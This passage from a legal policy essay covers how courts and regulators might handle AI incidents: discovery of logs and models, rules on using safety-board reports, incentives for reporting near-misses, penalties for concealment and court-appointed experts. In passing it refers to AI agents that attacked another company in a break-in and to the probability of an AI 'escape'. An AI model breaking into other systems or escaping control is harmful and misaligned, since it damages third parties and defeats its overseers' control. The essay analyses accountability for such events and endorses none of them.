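The developer usually has the logs, the prompts and the only copy of the model. A plaintiff can demand them, and federal procedure allows a party to test electronic material as well as copy it. That could include rerunning an agent from the moment of the incident. The developer would object to the cost, to the loss of trade secrets and, for a model that has already attacked another company, to the danger of handing it over. A judge could address some of these objections by having the tests run on the developer's premises under supervision. The judge would have to issue the order before anyone deleted the model.

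Federal law bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report in a suit for damages arising from a matter in that report. Parties may use the investigators' factual reports, which the Board's regulations treat separately. A plaintiff suing over the Potomac collision therefore couldn't use the Board's final report to prove the number of close approaches, but an expert could count them again from the flight data. No similar law covers AI incidents, so a plaintiff suing OpenAI could probably quote the company's technical report on the break-in.

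Developers may put less in their near-miss reports if a court could use them to award damages. If each disclosed near-miss costs a developer billions, few developers will volunteer one. Companies can also run an investigation through their lawyers, which protects much of the resulting analysis from disclosure. People who collect safety reports have long worried that legal consequences discourage reporting. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and controllers, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use those reports to punish them unless they involve accidents or crimes.

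The usual reply is to make reporting compulsory and concealment more expensive than disclosure. Suppose a reported incident costs D, a concealed one comes out with probability q, and the developer then pays D plus a penalty F. Reporting is cheaper when

F > D × (1 − q)/q

With a $6 billion charge and a one in four chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $18 billion to deter concealment, which is more than most developers could pay. If nine in ten concealed incidents are discovered, a $670 million penalty is enough. Compulsory reporting therefore depends on outsiders who can discover incidents, as Hugging Face did in July before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

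The law can also protect the analysis while leaving the facts open. A 2005 federal statute does this for hospitals, keeping their safety reviews, but not patients' medical records, out of lawsuits. A similar rule for AI would let plaintiffs obtain the logs but not the developer's frank account of its mistakes, so they would have to pay for their own event tree.

### A court's own expert or a public body

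Rule 706 allows a judge to appoint an expert whom both sides can question. Judges rarely do so, but in 1996 a federal judge appointed a panel of four scientists to review the evidence on silicone breast implants for thousands of lawsuits. A court-appointed expert could rerun a dangerous model without giving either side a copy, and would not work for either side. But the judge would appoint the expert after the incident, so the two sides would still argue over which end state to use, and the expert's choice could change c by a factor of thousands.

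A permanent body could set the end states and counting rules before anyone knew whom they would favour. The NRC's programme, with its independent analysts and published results, is a workable model. Congress would have to give an AI counterpart access to logs and models. A jury could probably hear its published findings under the hearsay exception for official investigations, unless Congress copied the restriction on using NTSB reports in court. That restriction might make developers more cooperative, but it would deprive courts of the best available estimate.

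Congress could also attach fixed civil penalties to bands of probability, such as those the NRC uses for precursors, important precursors and significant precursors. This would suit an event like Davis-Besse, whose classification was much more certain than its exact probability. It would help much less with the Hugging Face break-in, because the illustrative c for an escape ran from one in a million to one in a hundred. That range includes all three bands, so the two sides would still dispute which one applied.
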